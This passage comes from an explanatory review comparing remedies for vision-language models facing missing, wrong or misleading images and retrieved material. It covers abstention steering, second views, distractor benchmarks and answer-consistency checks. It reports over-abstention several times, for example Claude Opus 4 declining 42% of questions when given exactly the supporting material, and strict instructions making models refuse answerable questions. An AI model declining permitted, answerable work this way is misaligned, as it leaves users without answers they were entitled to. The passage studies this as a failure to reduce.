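The three features with the largest positive differences give an abstention direction, a, and the three with the largest negative differences give a commitment direction, c. While the model reads the prompt, the method changes its hidden state h to:

h + g × α × (a − c)

Here α is the maximum strength and g is a gate between 0 and 1 that rises with the activity of the abstention features. With the published settings, an input whose activity matches the average for abstentions gets 88% of the maximum strength, while one that matches the average for correct answers gets 12%. This should reduce over-abstention.

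The table compares the method against instructing the model to abstain and against the best check based on the model's confidence in its answer. The visual results are for LLaVA-1.6 Mistral 7B and the text results are for Qwen3.5-2B. MM-UPD consists of matched pairs, and a pair counts as correct only if the model answers one item correctly and abstains on the other. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Unchanged model | Instruction | Best confidence check | Dr. No |
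|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNK-VQA, answerable | 37.5 | 6.1 | 30.4 | 31.5 |
| UNK-VQA, unanswerable | 33.2 | 93.8 | 48.5 | 50.3 |
| MM-UPD, correct option removed | 24.6 | 37.7 | 41.3 | 30.2 |
| MM-UPD, options don't fit question | 37.2 | 50.5 | 49.4 | 45.5 |
| MM-UPD, question doesn't fit image | 53.4 | 52.3 | 54.9 | 57.6 |
| Mathematics text, answerable | 71.3 | 67.5 | 68.9 | 69.2 |
| Mathematics text, unanswerable | 71.0 | 82.4 | 84.9 | 88.2 |

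The instruction made LLaVA refuse nearly everything on UNK-VQA, while steering gave a much better balance. But steering was only one or two points better than the confidence check, which asked the model whether its answer was correct. Steering without the sparse autoencoder also did almost as well (33.1% and 45.2%). Hasanov and colleagues write that their method beat the instruction on all three parts of MM-UPD, but in their own figures it did so on only one.

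Among text tasks, steering worked best on mathematics. It did not help on MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several passages, and where the unsteered model balanced answering and abstaining slightly better.

Steering added about 1% to the running time and half a gigabyte of memory, but it requires access to the model's internals and a sparse autoencoder trained for that model. Hasanov and colleagues also chose different settings for UNK-VQA and MM-UPD using separate validation questions, so a new kind of gap may need its own examples. The gate steers most strongly when the model already detects a problem, so it would probably do little for a bird that can be identified only by sound, because models showed no sign of detecting a problem in that case.

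### Another view or more data about the same one

A more cautious model still leaves the user without an answer, but more evidence might supply one. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 209 views in which the smaller of two wall-mounted objects looked larger. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash each view alone, then with the objects' distances in words, a colour-coded map of estimated distances, or a second view taken at roughly the same distance from both objects.

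In principle, the distances are nearly enough to tell which painting is wider, because real width is roughly proportional to apparent width multiplied by distance. If one painting spans 300 pixels at 1.5 metres and another spans 240 pixels at 2.5 metres, the products are 450 and 600, so the second is about a third wider although it looks narrower. Gemini mostly became uncertain when given the distances in words. With the map, it gave the true relation more often (33% against 25%) but also followed appearances more often (65% against 57%).

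Adding the second view was clearly the most effective of the three approaches. It raised the share of Gemini's answers that gave the true relation from 25% to 51% and reduced answers based on appearance. In the main test, Gemini answered 67% of questions correctly when it saw only views of the second kind. The two sets of questions differ, but the gap suggests that the misleading view may still have influenced the model when a better one was available.

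### When the extra material is wrong

A system that searches for evidence may retrieve pages or pictures that don't contain the answer. In *Benchmarking Deflection and Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Moratelli, Davis and colleagues (2026) test how models handle this with VLM-DeflectionBench, a set of 2,775 questions that need outside knowledge. They removed questions that any of four open models could answer without retrieved material. Each remaining question comes with material that supports the answer and with distractors, which are similar passages or images that don't. The researchers told the models to rely only on the material supplied.

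The table shows results in percent with supporting material only, with two distractors added, and with distractors only, where the model should decline.

| Model | Supporting only: right | Mixed: right | Mixed: wrong | Distractors only: declined | Distractors only: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 73.1 | 59.5 | 25.5 | 61.2 | 34.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8 | 51.0 | 20.5 | 76.1 | 22.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 49.1 | 32.1 | 8.5 | 88.3 | 11.1 |
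| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 61.0 | 45.2 | 49.5 | 13.7 | 83.9 |

Claude Opus 4 was the most cautious of these models when the material was useless, but it also declined to answer 42% of questions when it had exactly the material it needed. Its accuracy on mixed material fell from 42% with one distractor to 27% with ten.

Stricter instructions don't solve the problem, because they can also lower accuracy when the answer is available. When Mistral-Small-3.1 was given only distractors, the strictest instructions raised its abstention rate from 58% to 98%. When the answer was included among the distractors, they cut its accuracy from 58% to 9%. Claude Opus 4 changed much less in both cases.

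Models had particular trouble when the supporting evidence was an image and the distractors were text. On questions with image evidence, Claude Opus 4 answered 35% correctly with image distractors and 29% with text ones, while Keye-1.5-8B fell from 9% to 1%. Moratelli and colleagues conclude that misleading text overrides correct visual evidence. That is a little strong, because both models gave fewer wrong answers with text distractors and mostly declined to answer. The text seems to have stopped them from using the image more often than it led them to a false answer.

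### Comparing answers with and without the image

A system can also check an answer before the user sees it. For example, it can pose the question to the model with and without the image, and withhold the answer if the two replies agree. Ben-Levi and colleagues use this kind of comparison to label replies as mirage-like, though they don't propose it as a filter.

The check takes roughly as much computation as a second answer. The text-only request has no image to process, but the model still has to write a full reply, including any long reasoning. If the replies are free text, another model may have to compare them to see whether they agree. Running the two requests in parallel saves time but not computation.

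The check also withholds many right answers, because a model can often guess what the image would show. In Asadi and colleagues' results on MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 got 829 of 1,730 multiple-choice questions right without the images and about 1,315 right with them. It must therefore have got at least 414 questions right both times, and the check would have withheld all of those answers, nearly a third of the ones it got right with the images.

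A model can pass the check even when a misleading image leads it to the wrong answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually abstained on the size questions when it had no image, but answered based on apparent size when it had one, so the image changed its answer and the answer was still wrong.

Other checks measure whether the image fits the question, without generating a second answer. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah and colleagues (2026) use CLIP, an existing model that can compare images with text, and track how closely parts of the image match the question from layer to layer. Across 14 models, mirage rates fell from 57–75% to 7.5%. The method correctly classified images as related, unrelated, or blank or noisy 83.5% of the time, so it may block some images that are related to the question.

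Ahmed and colleagues compared such checks with their training method on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. One check used SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, and another used a probe on Qwen's hidden states.

| Remedy | Mirages on blank or wrong images | False abstentions on correct images | Right answers on correct images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 1.6% | 55.2% |
| Instruction to abstain | 7.0% | 38.0% | Not reported |
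| Judge whether the image fits, then answer | 0.8% | 71.4% | Not reported |
| SigLIP check | 6.0% | 25.8% | 38.4% |
| Hidden-state probe | 5.4% | 38.2% | 40.2% |
| Two-stage training | 6.0% | 29.2% | 45.4% |

The SigLIP check prevented as many mirages as the training and wrongly declined slightly fewer questions. Unlike a check, which can only discard answers, training can also improve them. The trained model gave more right answers, perhaps partly because its training included ordinary questions from the same collections.

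### Matching the remedy to the gap

| Remedy | Absent or wrong image | Hidden fact | Misleading view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to abstain | Helps, with many false abstentions | Helps if the model registers the gap | Little evidence |
| TIDE | Very good for blank images, weak for similar wrong ones | Not shown | Not shown |
| Training on rooms | Not shown | Good in similar rooms | Abstains but rarely finds the true answer |
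| Steering | Modest gain when the question doesn't fit the image | Modest gain at best | Not shown |
| Another view | Helps if it is the right image | Helps if it shows the fact | Helps about a quarter of the time |
| Comparing answers with and without the image | Helps, but withholds good guesses | Unreliable | Fails when the image changes the answer |

When an image is missing, the best fix is usually in the program that calls the model. Before sending the question, the program can check that the image file exists, opens and isn't blank. This takes almost no computation and doesn't make the model decline other questions. The program can also compare the patient or order number attached to the file with the one in the request, which may catch a wrong image that looks like the right one.

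When an image doesn't show a fact, a model must detect that the fact is missing and have a way to find it. Asking explicitly whether the question can be answered, as He and Chen did, can help with detection. Another photograph, a menu or a database can then supply the fact. The active verifiers get missing facts this way, by opening settings on a live computer.

A misleading view is harder to handle because the model may not detect the problem. If an app often has to compare sizes, the developer can always require photographs from two positions. The app then doesn't have to rely on the model to recognize a misleading photograph, but users have to take a second one even when the first would have been enough.
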